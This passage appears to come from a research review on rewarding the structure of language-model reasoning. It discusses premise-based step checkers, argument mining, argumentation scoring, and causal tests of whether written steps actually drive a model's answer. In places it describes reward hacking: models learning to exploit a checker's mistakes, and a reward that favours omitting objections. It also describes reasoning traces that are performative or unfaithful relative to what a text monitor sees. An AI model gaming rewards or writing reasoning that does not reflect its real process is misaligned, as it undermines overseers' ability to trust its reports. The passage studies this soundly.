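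The Thinking Reward Model seems to do much better, agreeing with 88.6% of its validation labels. On the same pairs, the process reward model ReasonFlux-PRM agreed with 62.5% of the labels. Another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, agreed with 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

However, these figures measure agreement with a rubric. Both traces in every pair have the right answer, and only one of the rubric's four criteria directly concerns the validity of individual steps. A process reward model that checks for incorrect steps has little basis for scoring the tidier of two valid traces higher. Its low score and the Thinking Reward Model's high score therefore don't show which is better at finding errors.

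The evaluation is also circular. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label the pairs, then used the same model and rubric to judge the reasoning of the models trained with the resulting reward. Those models scored higher than the ones trained with an outcome reward alone, so training did move them towards reasoning that DeepSeek rates highly. But if DeepSeek misses some kind of invalid step, the labels, the reward and the final evaluation will probably all miss it too. The accuracy gains are separate evidence, but they measure answers rather than reasoning.

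An appendix reports a check of the labels on 400 of the pairs. Excluding ties, three other models agreed with the labels between 86.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 93.0% (GPT-5.4) of the time, in line with the 90% agreement of the three human experts. The preferences are therefore not unique to DeepSeek. But Zhang and colleagues had already discarded pairs on which DeepSeek's verdict was inconsistent, so the remaining pairs were probably easier to judge than average. The experts also compared whole traces without marking false steps.

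Marking false steps is hard even for specialists. When the physicists and the AI debate both found an error in the same physics solution, they chose the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where it was. A fair test of a structural score should probably check whether the score detects that a trace has an error before checking whether it finds the false step.

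### Checking each step against its premises

A more promising use of the graph is to select which earlier steps a checker reads. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A language model identifies each step's premises, then checks the step alone for calculation errors and with only its premises for logical errors. A program then follows the graph's edges to flag what they call accumulation errors, which are steps that are correct in themselves but depend on a wrong step.

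In the altered pens trace, the checker would read step 5 together with steps 1 and 4 and reject 7 × 4 = 24. Step 7 follows from step 5, so it would pass the first two tests, but the program would flag it because it relies on step 5's error. Step 4 would not be flagged.

*Graph of Verification* (2025), which also checks steps in order of dependence, gives an example of why the links between steps matter. Someone starts in 1st place, falls back 5, moves ahead 2, falls behind 3 and jumps ahead 1. The solution gives the positions as 6th, 8th, 11th and 12th. Checking the second move shows that "8th" is wrong, because moving ahead 2 from 6th leads to 4th. But "11th" does follow from "8th" and "falls behind 3", so only its link to the earlier error shows that it can't be trusted.

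Mukherjee and colleagues tested their method on school and competition maths. The next table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Checker | What it reads | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
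| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Across four datasets, which included solutions with correct answers and solutions with planted errors, the premises raised GPT-4o's average accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The reference labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 of them by hand, they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

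The premise method also changes the checker's task, as well as what it reads. Instead of giving a single verdict, as in the baseline, the checker answers separate questions about calculation and logic, and a program identifies inherited errors. Much of the gain on inherited errors probably comes from that program, which automatically accounts for every parent step the checker has marked wrong.

Premises also made the checkers flag more correct steps as wrong. On MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If its mistakes were all independent false alarms, a ten-step solution would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm, up from 13%. The accuracy of the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.6% to 51.0% on the same solutions, and its overall accuracy on MATH also fell. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and current models may well raise fewer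 false alarms.

Natural errors were also harder to find than planted ones. When given the premises, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but 65% in solutions where the model had made the errors itself. Tests that rely on planted errors will therefore tend to overstate a checker's accuracy.

Premise checking works well even when the graph is imperfect. On MATH, GPT-4o found about 90% of the premises, but about 31% of those it listed were unnecessary. It still classified 76.5% of steps correctly with this list, compared with 76.8% with the reference premises. An unnecessary premise only gives the checker more to read, while a missing one can make a valid step look unsupported. A shape score is more sensitive to unnecessary premises because any extra edge can change it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also uses premise checking, asking GPT-5 for the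 earlier steps that should make each new step fully verifiable.

### Which combinations catch which errors

A model can link the steps of its reasoning correctly and still get their content wrong. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave models source paragraphs and questions that require several facts. Each question was already divided into smaller ones, which the models had to answer and link. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.981 for its links but 0.468 for its answers. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower on links (0.909) but higher on answers (0.625). The answer score counts shared words, so it also penalises correct answers that are worded differently. GPT-5's answers were therefore probably better than 0.468 suggests.

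Liu, Fu and Wu also compared ways of using a graph to estimate confidence in an answer. Putting a correct graph in the prompt helped little. Using the graph to calculate confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although it worked less well when a model had drawn the edges.

Simply adding text to a structural classifier doesn't reliably help either. When CoT2Graph added a numerical representation of each step's text, the classifier's accuracy at predicting right answers fell from 70.5% to 64.8%, perhaps because it had fewer than 450 traces to learn from. Structure seems to help most in choosing what a separate content check examines. The table shows how this would work for five faults in the pens trace.

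| Fault | Effect on the graph | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 gives 7 × 4 = 24 | None | Checking the calculation by itself, or having a program do it |
| Step 5 gives 7 + 4 = 11 | None | Checking step 5 against its premises, since it adds packs to pounds |
| Step 1 gives the price of a pack as 5 pounds | None | Checking step 1 against the question |
| Step 7 names no earlier step | The answer loses its only parent | Shape, if the program knows which node is the answer |
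| The model stops at step 4 and answers 7 | Fewer nodes, but still a path to the answer | Checking the answer against the question |

*Graph of Verification* runs the last of these checks separately, after all the steps have passed. Among the training rewards, the one from Chen and colleagues comes closest to this separation, since an annotator judges the steps and the graph determines how far the effects of an error extend. The automatic checks on the annotations cover only format and alignment, so the reward reflects a false step only if the annotator catches it.

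Content checks lack much of shape's appeal as a reward. The premise method needs one model call per step to find the premises and two more to check the step, so a 456-step trace would take nearly 1,400 calls. A model trained against the checker could also learn to exploit its mistakes, as it can with a process reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their checker on finished solutions from models that had never been rewarded for passing its checks.

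## What does research on the structure of human arguments add?

Most of the evidence so far comes from maths and science, where problems have answers and each step is right or wrong. But structural rewards are most attractive for tasks with no answer key, such as planning and advice, where reasons make a conclusion more or less convincing. Argument mining researchers have studied this kind of reasoning for years, often in student essays. They have graphed the arguments in essays, measured how well people agree on those graphs, and tested whether argument structure predicts an essay's mark.

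### Finding claims and reasons

An argument, as defined by Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, consists of a claim, which is a controversial statement, and premises, which are reasons for or against it. Argument mining means finding these parts in a text, telling claims from premises, and linking them with support or attack relations. Stab and Gurevych wrote an essay in favour of cloning to illustrate their scheme. This is one of its paragraphs, paraphrased:

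| Part | Statement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Cloning will help people who need organ transplants | the essay's main standpoint |
| Premise 1 | Cloned organs will match the patient's blood group and tissue | the claim |
| Premise 2 | They can grow from the patient's own stem cells | premise 1 |
| Premise 3 | Cloning shortens the healing process | the claim |
| Premise 4 | Suitable donors are very rare | premise 3 |
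| Premise 5 | Growing organs by cloning cuts the waiting time | premise 3 |

In a later paragraph, the writer concedes that armies could misuse cloning, then attacks that concession by arguing that such misuse is very unlikely.

Readers could disagree about the links even in this made-up example. Premises 4 and 5 are about waiting for an organ, not healing after a transplant, so another reader might link them directly to the claim.

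### Do people agree on the links?

Stab and Gurevych collected 402 essays from an online forum where students post their writing for feedback. Three annotators independently marked up 80 of them using 31 pages of guidelines. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.88 for the main standpoint, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for other claims. It was 0.71 for support links and 0.74 for attack links.

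A kappa of 0.71 is respectable, but the breakdown of disagreements shows that when one annotator marked a support link, another marked the same link only about 60% of the time. That rate would imply a kappa of about 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the reported value. The scheme also simplifies linking by allowing links only within a paragraph and giving each premise exactly one target.

School essays gave a similar result. Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*, had experts annotate 1,320 German essays by fifth and ninth graders. On a scale like kappa's, the annotators' agreement was 0.81 for the components (claims, premises and so on) but 0.58 for the relations between them. The 0.58 covers only components that at least two of the three annotators had marked in nearly the same place.

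People agree less about edges than about nodes, even in short texts written to persuade. The same ambiguity probably causes some of the errors in graphs of model traces, and a better extraction program would not remove it.

### Do programs learn what an argument is?

Programs also identify links less accurately than components. Kawarada, Hirao and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task*, trained FLAN-T5, a language model from 2022, to copy out a text's arguments with labels and links added. On Stab and Gurevych's essays, its F1 score was 0.80 for components and 0.61 for links. Its F1 for links was 0.48 in medical abstracts and 0.34 in public comments on proposed regulations. The best F1 for edges in model traces, Gemini-3-Pro's 0.646, is close to the 0.61 for links in essays, although the tasks differ.

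These scores come from models tested on the kind of text they were trained on. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four models on each of 17 datasets and tested them on all the others. The task was only to decide whether a sentence contains an argument. The best models for each dataset averaged an F1 of 0.79 on that dataset. On other datasets, 97% of results were below that average and 62% were below 0.65.

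Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation and function words such as "because" and "therefore", which left the topic of a sentence but few signs that it was arguing for something. Across all pairs of datasets, the average scores of the three standard models fell by 0.02 or less, so these models had apparently learned which topics and words went with the label "argument" in each dataset. A fourth model, trained further on what arguments have in common across topics, did slightly better on the original text and lost more when the words were removed, so it seems to have relied more on argumentative language.

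The datasets also define arguments differently, so some of the drop comes from conflicting labels. And all four models are relatives of BERT, which predates the current generation of chatbots. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without any special training. GPT-5.2 did best. It was right 78.0% of the time on a dataset where each sentence supports a position, opposes it or makes no argument, while always answering "no argument" would score about 56%. It got 91.9% on debate websites, where every item is for or against.

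An earlier hybrid of BERT and GPT-4 scored 68.5% and 89.5% on the same two collections, so newer models have improved, but they still missed implicit criticism and struggled with complex arguments. Rephrasing the prompt and combining answers from several prompts by vote typically changed the results by 2 to 8 points. The test also gave the model the thesis and asked about one argument at a time, which is much easier than recovering all the links in an essay.

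### Do well-structured essays get better marks?

The question about structural rewards arose earlier in essay scoring, because a program that marks essays by their structure could reward form without substance. Beigman Klebanov, Stab and colleagues (2016), in *Argumentation*, give the example of a complaint about a mayor who has switched to a new rubbish collector. In one version, the policy is flawed because the mayor ignored the ugly colour of the new trucks. In another, it is flawed because the mayor ignored the pollution the trucks cause. Both versions support the claim with a specific reason, but only the pollution is a good reason to object.

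Beigman Klebanov and colleagues tested how often the form of a sentence in an argument fails to match its content. They used exam essays in which people had marked each sentence that raised a relevant criticism. They ran Stab and Gurevych's program on the essays and predicted a relevant criticism wherever it found a premise. Sentences where the program found a premise but people had marked no relevant criticism were about three times as common as marked sentences where it found no premise.

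They then tried to predict the overall marks of 2,023 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They used nine measures of argument structure, such as the number of claims and the average number of premises per claim. The next table shows how closely the predictions agreed with human marks, using a form of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

| What the scorer uses | Agreement with human marks |
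|---|---|
| Argument structure | 0.344 |
| Number of words | 0.518 |
| Both | 0.540 |

Argument structure predicts marks, but word count predicts them much better, and adding structure to word count improves the prediction by only 0.022. Graphs of model traces also often had only a small advantage over length. The scorer also can't distinguish an argument that objects to trucks because they are ugly from one that objects because they pollute, since changing the reason leaves all nine measures the same.

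Length is a weak baseline, so Nguyen and Litman (2018), in *Argument Mining for Improving the Automated Scoring of Persuasive Essays*, added 33 argument features to scorers that already used measures such as vocabulary and spelling or grammar. The argument features improved scoring even when the training and test essays answered different questions. But the number of argument components correlated above 0.7 with essay length, so some of these features partly measure how much a student wrote.

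Stahl and colleagues used a stronger text-based scorer, a language model trained to predict marks from the essays. When the model also used what it had learned about argument structure, agreement on overall quality rose from 0.648 to 0.686, compared with 0.746 for human raters. Agreement on the structure rating unexpectedly fell from 0.575 to 0.546, although a difference that small could be chance. The experiment used the labels of passages but not the links between them, so it doesn't show that the graph's edges help.

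Crossley's *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality* provides the best evidence that links between parts of an argument matter. The relationships between higher- and lower-level argument features predicted human ratings of the essays, as did the distances between features. The presence of claims and other features did not, in most cases. How an essay's parts fit together can therefore be informative about its quality, but the writers in these studies were not adjusting their essays to a structural score, as a model does during training.

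### Computing the strength of a claim

If each reason in a graph of supports and attacks has a number for its strength, a fixed rule can calculate how strong the claim is. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a rule an argumentation semantics. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses one called DF-QuAD to decide whether factual claims are true, false or uncertain. "Neurosymbolic" means that a neural network supplies the arguments and their scores, and a formal rule calculates the result from them.

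Each argument gets a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is by itself. DF-QuAD combines the scores on each side into a single force:

F = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

If the supporting force F⁺ is greater than the attacking force F⁻, a claim with base score b has the strength

b + (1 − b)(F⁺ − F⁻)

If the attacking force is greater, the strength is

b − b(F⁻ − F⁺)

In an example with invented scores, two arguments support the claim that cloning will help people who need transplants, and one attacks it. The supporting arguments are that cloned organs will match the patient (0.8) and that they will cut the waiting time (0.5). The attacking argument is that growing a whole organ may prove impossible (0.6). The supporting force is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, and the attacking force is 0.6. Freedman and colleagues always start the claim at a neutral 0.5, so its strength is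 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.65. They call a claim true if its strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain in between, so this claim is uncertain.

The formula counts every argument as new evidence. If the model repeated the first argument in different words, again with a score of 0.8, the supporting force would rise to 0.98 and the claim's strength to 0.69. That paraphrase alone would change the verdict from uncertain to true. Freedman and colleagues ask the model for unique arguments, but the formula doesn't check for repetition.

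### Rewarding the verdict

Freedman and colleagues train two parts of the system. The first part assigns the base scores. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training program can trace an error in the verdict back to the scores that caused it and adjust them. The second part writes the arguments and learns through GRPO. Its reward is 100 if the claim's strength falls in the right range and drops steadily to −100 as the strength moves away from that range. If the claim about cloning counted as true, the three arguments above would receive a reward of 95.

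The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on two sets of claims. The first has equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims. The second comes from real fact-checks, and its scores give the three verdicts equal weight. Guessing would score about 33% on both.

| Method | Balanced set | Real fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on verdicts | 65.9% | 44.6% |
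| Direct answer, GRPO on verdicts | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Argument graph, every base score 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Argument graph, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| The same, with trained arguments | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Argument graph, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Both parts trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

When every base score is 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments there are on each side. This setting is the closest the experiment comes to testing the graph's shape alone, and it gave the worst results. Most of the improvement came from learning how much each argument should count. Training the model to write better arguments added 0.6 and 2.0 points when the base scores were untrained, both within the margin of error, and nothing when the base scores were trained.

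The 67.7% comes from the version that did best on separate validation claims. Three other trained versions scored 58% to 59% on the balanced set, so the gain may depend heavily on details of the training. Even the best version was not clearly more accurate than answering directly.

Its main advantage is that anyone can see how the arguments and scores led to the verdict, and can change a score and recalculate. Freedman and colleagues call this explanation faithful by construction. It is faithful to the calculation, but the arguments themselves may still be false or incomplete. If the model left out the objection that growing an organ may be impossible, the claim's strength would rise from 0.65 to 0.95. When the correct verdict is "true", the reward therefore favours leaving out a reasonable objection over answering it.

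### A gated reward for scientific argument

In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) train small Llama models to handle scientific arguments. The tasks include finding claims in grant proposals, deciding whether evidence supports a claim, and writing replies to peer reviewers. Given the correct answers, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes short justifications for them. The small models first learn to imitate these justifications, then train with GRPO.

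The reward is a weighted sum of four scores, multiplied by a gate. The scores cover the correctness of the answer, the consistency of the reasoning, the share of the reasoning that comes from the source text, and the format. The gate is

σ(0.2(length − τ)) × σ(8 × coverage)

where σ is the sigmoid function used earlier, τ is a target length for the reasoning, and coverage measures its overlap with the source. The gate is meant to stop a model from earning a high reward with a correct answer and little reasoning. But reasoning with no overlap at all still keeps half its reward, since σ(0) is 0.5, while reasoning ten tokens shorter than τ keeps at most 12% (if the length is in tokens). A model could pass both parts by copying enough of the source. Nothing in the reward depends on which statement supports which, so it rewards some signs of careful argument but not the structure of the argument.

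Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each of the four scores removed in turn, but did not test removing the gate. Without the score for correct answers, accuracy at classifying evidence fell from 69% to 8%. Removing the consistency score raised accuracy at finding claims from 85% to 99%. It also raised accuracy at detecting evidence from 71% to 99.5%, but the F1 score fell from 0.43 to 0.33, which suggests that the model was giving the most common answer almost every time. They kept the consistency score hoping it would reduce logical errors, but these tests don't measure that.

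The larger of the two trained models, with 3 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o3 at telling whether an author's reply agrees with a reviewer, disputes the point or does neither, a task on which o3 got 49.5% right. In a separate test, training the smaller model to imitate the written justifications as well as the answers raised its accuracy at finding claims from 48% to 93.5%. As with the shuffled traces discussed earlier, training on examples of reasoning helped more clearly than rewarding the form of the reasoning.

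### How far the comparison with model traces goes

The comparison works best when a model gives advice or defends a judgement, because its reasons then add up much as they do in an essay. It works less well for calculations, because DF-QuAD treats premises as separate reasons, any of which could be enough. In the pens trace, calculating the cost in step 5 requires both the number of packs and the price of a pack. If the price is certain, with a score of 1, and the number of packs is wrong, with a score of 0, DF-QuAD gives a supporting force of 1 − 0 × 1 = 1. The cost then gets the maximum strength of 1, despite the wrong number of packs.

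Argument theorists call premises "linked" if they support a conclusion only together and "convergent" if each supports it separately. Stab and Gurevych chose not to mark the difference, because it is often unclear in everyday writing and can be added in a later analysis. In a calculation, the difference is usually clear and determines whether the step is valid.

Their rule that each premise has a single target would also damage a graph of a trace. In the pens trace, step 1 leads to steps 2, 4 and 5, and step 5 leads to steps 6 and 7, so keeping one target for each step would remove three of the seven edges.

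Abandoned attempts have no good equivalent in an essay either. In step 3, the model rejects the price per pen, which looks like an attack on step 2. An unanswered objection weakens an essay's conclusion, but an abandoned attempt in a trace can leave the answer as well supported as before.

A teacher can mark an essay fairly without knowing whether its reasons are what convinced the student, but explaining why a model gave its answer requires the causal graph.

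## Does the written graph match the steps the model relies on?

Nobody can read the causal graph directly from a trace. To find it, researchers change something and watch what the model does next. Suppose they want to know whether step 5 of the pens trace depends on step 4. They change step 4 from "42/6 = 7 packs" to "42/6 = 8 packs", delete everything after it, and have the model continue. The model could respond in three ways:

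- It writes 8 × 4 = 32 and answers 32 pounds.
- It notices the mistake, recalculates 42/6 = 7, and answers 28.
- It writes 7 × 4 = 28 without comment, as if step 4 had never changed.

The written graph has an edge 4→5 in every case, but only the first response confirms that edge. In the third, the model must have got its 7 from somewhere else, probably by redoing the division with the numbers in the question.

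Researchers also use several other tests:

| Test | What the researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove a step and have the model rewrite a later one | Whether the later step changes |
| Resampling | Have the model continue many times from just before a step | How the answers differ when the step comes out differently |
| Forced answer | Stop the trace early and make the model answer at once | How soon the model can give its final answer |
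| Probe | Train a small program to predict the answer from the model's internal states | How soon those states contain the answer |
| Patching | Replace the internal states at a step with those from another run | Whether the step's content reaches the answer |

### Easy and hard problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran the editing test on three small models. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, then altered one step near the start, middle or end of the trace. The table gives each model's original accuracy, followed by how often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

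| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

On GSM8K, whose problems are much like the pens one, Gemma silently ignored the edit 94.5% of the time and openly corrected it 1.6% of the time. The split between ignoring and correcting depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that classified the responses, but the share of wrong answers doesn't.

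Gemma and Llama relied more on their written steps on problems that were harder for them. This makes sense, because a model has less need of written steps when it can solve the problem without them. But the differences may be smaller than they appear in the table. Two people classified a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the error carried through in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

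The kind of edit also matters, although Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to whether an edit changed a number or made a false claim in words. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for false claims. On GSM8K, the figures were 3.9% and 6.5%. So on hard problems, the model relies on an edited step mostly when the edit affects something the model needs.

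The DeepSeek model was much less affected by the edits, despite its low accuracy. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught it to check itself. But they edited the solution it wrote after its thinking. If the original thinking was still in the prompt, the model could have copied the right value from there.

### Editing a declared structure

Somov and colleagues ran the test most relevant to declared graphs, using tasks where a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In RiceChem, for example, the model marks a chemistry answer against six to eight true-or-false items, then adds up the points. If the researchers flip an item from true to false, the total should change by a known amount.

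They tested 12 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The next table shows the averages over all 12.

| Task | Structure | Decision | Decision fits the model's own structure | Decision also fits after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Marking checklist | Score | 63% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Verdict on a claim | 70% | 46% |
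| TabFact | Query on a table | Whether the table supports a statement | 29% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | Record of a program's variables | The program's output | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest drop. On CRUXEval, its output matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but it matched both the original record and an edited version in only 16%. It apparently worked out the output from the program itself and ignored the edited record. Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker coder, fell only from 60% to 43%. On RiceChem, where the model needs the checklist to calculate the score, the three largest models lost only 6 to 13 points. A more capable model may therefore depend less on the structure it writes if it has another way to get the answer.

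Most models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake, so correcting a model's checklist may not correct its decision.

Somov and colleagues then tried three remedies. Telling the model to trust the edited structure raised Qwen3-8B's score after edits from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer responses that follow the edits worked better on RiceChem, raising the score to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training made the model more consistent with the structure it wrote, but did not make it rely on that structure more. The share of decisions that fitted the model's own structure rose from 72% to 93%, while the share that also fitted after an edit fell from 31% to 29%.

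The most effective remedy was to have the model pass its structure to a program that calculates the decision, which cut most of the gaps to under 3 points. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the problem was difficulty with the calculation. That may be true for adding up points, but it doesn't explain Qwen's results on CRUXEval, where they conclude that the model was bypassing its structure. The program also prevents the model from doing this, so the smaller gaps don't show that the model would use the structure when deciding by itself.

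These models had no training in writing graphs, and Qwen3's reasoning mode was off. The edits also changed the contents of a structure but left its declared links unchanged. The same test on a model trained with the Graph Reasoning Paradigm could give a different result.

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, tested whether steps depend on the premises they cite. He gave GPT-4o 50 logic puzzles made of statements such as "every wumpus is a tumpus", replaced one category with an invented word, and checked which conclusions changed. The test detected all 150 dependencies in which a premise determines the category in the conclusion. It also found 30 cases where a step cited a premise but did not change when the premise did.

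Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correct solutions contained a step that did not respond to a premise it needed, but all of these cases involved a premise like "Alex is a wumpus". If the test renames "wumpus" everywhere, the conclusion "Alex is a tumpus" should stay the same even when the model uses both this premise and the rule that every wumpus is a tumpus. The figure is therefore better evidence that the test misses this kind of dependence than that the model reasons badly.

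### The True-Thinking Score

A single edit can miss a step that the model uses but could replace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers slightly altered. Each time, they stop the trace just after the step, make the model answer, and compare the probability of its original final answer when the step is intact and when its numbers are altered. The True-Thinking Score is

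TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

where N is the difference in probability with the earlier steps intact and S is the difference with them altered. N measures whether the model needs the step, and S whether the step can lead it to the answer without reliable support.

Here is how this might work for step 5 of the pens trace, with invented probabilities:

| Earlier steps | Probability of 28 if step 5 is correct | Probability of 28 if step 5 gives 29 | Difference |
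|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.90 | N = 0.08 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | S = 0.50 |

The score is 0.29. N is small because the model can redo the multiplication from steps 1 and 4, but S shows that it does read step 5.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. In one kind of failure, a check gave the correct value, but the model still used an altered number from earlier in the trace.

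The score identifies steps that matter. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its average MATH trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper describes this reduction as 66%, but it is one third.

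But "decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unable to answer yet, so the probability of the right answer is close to 0 whether or not a step is correct. The step then scores near 0, even if everything later depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps tend to score higher. Jia and Mu, who let the model continue reasoning after an edit, found the reverse, with early edits leading to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time and late ones 22.5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss causal routes and doesn't reconstruct a full causal graph.

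### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning can also be performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if undecided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this by comparing a probe, a forced answer and a monitor at each point in a trace. The monitor was another language model that judged whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

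On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer accurately predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace, then subtracted the probe's rate from the monitor's. If the probe's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points and the monitor's by 50, the result would be roughly 0.4.

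| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These numbers are not shares of performative steps. A constant gap between probe and monitor would give a result of 0, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 doesn't mean that everything the model knew was in the text. The results still differ greatly between benchmarks, at least for DeepSeek-R1, and using forced answers in place of the probe gave a similar pattern.

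Some of the hesitation in the traces reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared less than half as often per step in these traces as in the rest. An abandoned branch may therefore be a sign of real uncertainty, and a structural reward that penalises it could remove useful information along with the waste.

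In a wider study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they checked whether the model's internal states gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% came at steps where the internal probability barely changed. They interpret these as steps the model wrote after it had settled on its answer.

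Two interventions support this interpretation. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing the text of other steps lowered it more.

The timing measure itself is less convincing. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 89.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3% for the 14B version and 89.7% for the 32B version. It is hard to see why the 14B model would reason so differently from the other two, so the measure may be sensitive to something else, such as how each model represents the answer before writing it.

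The lowest agreement, 4.4%, was for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task that requires finding a route through a graph. Across five models, agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, though ProsQA strongly influenced this result. So a trace can improve a model's accuracy and still be a poor record of when the model reached its answer.

### Redundant steps and unnatural edits

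A model that ignores an edit to a step may still have used the original step. In the pens example, the model might normally take the 7 from step 4 but repeat the division when that step contains an obviously wrong 8. The editing test shows that the model can reach the same answer without a correct step 4, but it doesn't rule out that the model used step 4 in its original answer.

Deletion has a similar problem, because the model can write step 4 again after the researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they have to resample before a step's content stops reappearing, and measure the step's effect on the answer once it is gone. They also found that handmade edits had smaller and less stable effects on models' decisions than selecting alternatives the model had written itself.

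Levy and colleagues' deletion test can also find dependencies that are less important than they look. In their problem about a runner, deleting an introductory remark led the model to replace its statement of the sprint's length with a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". The model might still have stated the length one sentence later, so the remark may have affected the next sentence without affecting which facts the model used.

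However, such remarks can matter. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty had more influence than those containing calculations or recalled facts. An inferred graph that records only which results a step uses would leave out much of this influence.

Patching changes the model's internal states rather than the text, so it avoids unnatural text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two Qwen3 models lists of invented facts and had them follow a chain of two to six facts, stating the result of each step. They then ran each model on a version with one fact changed, copied its internal states at the affected result into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed to the one implied by the new fact.

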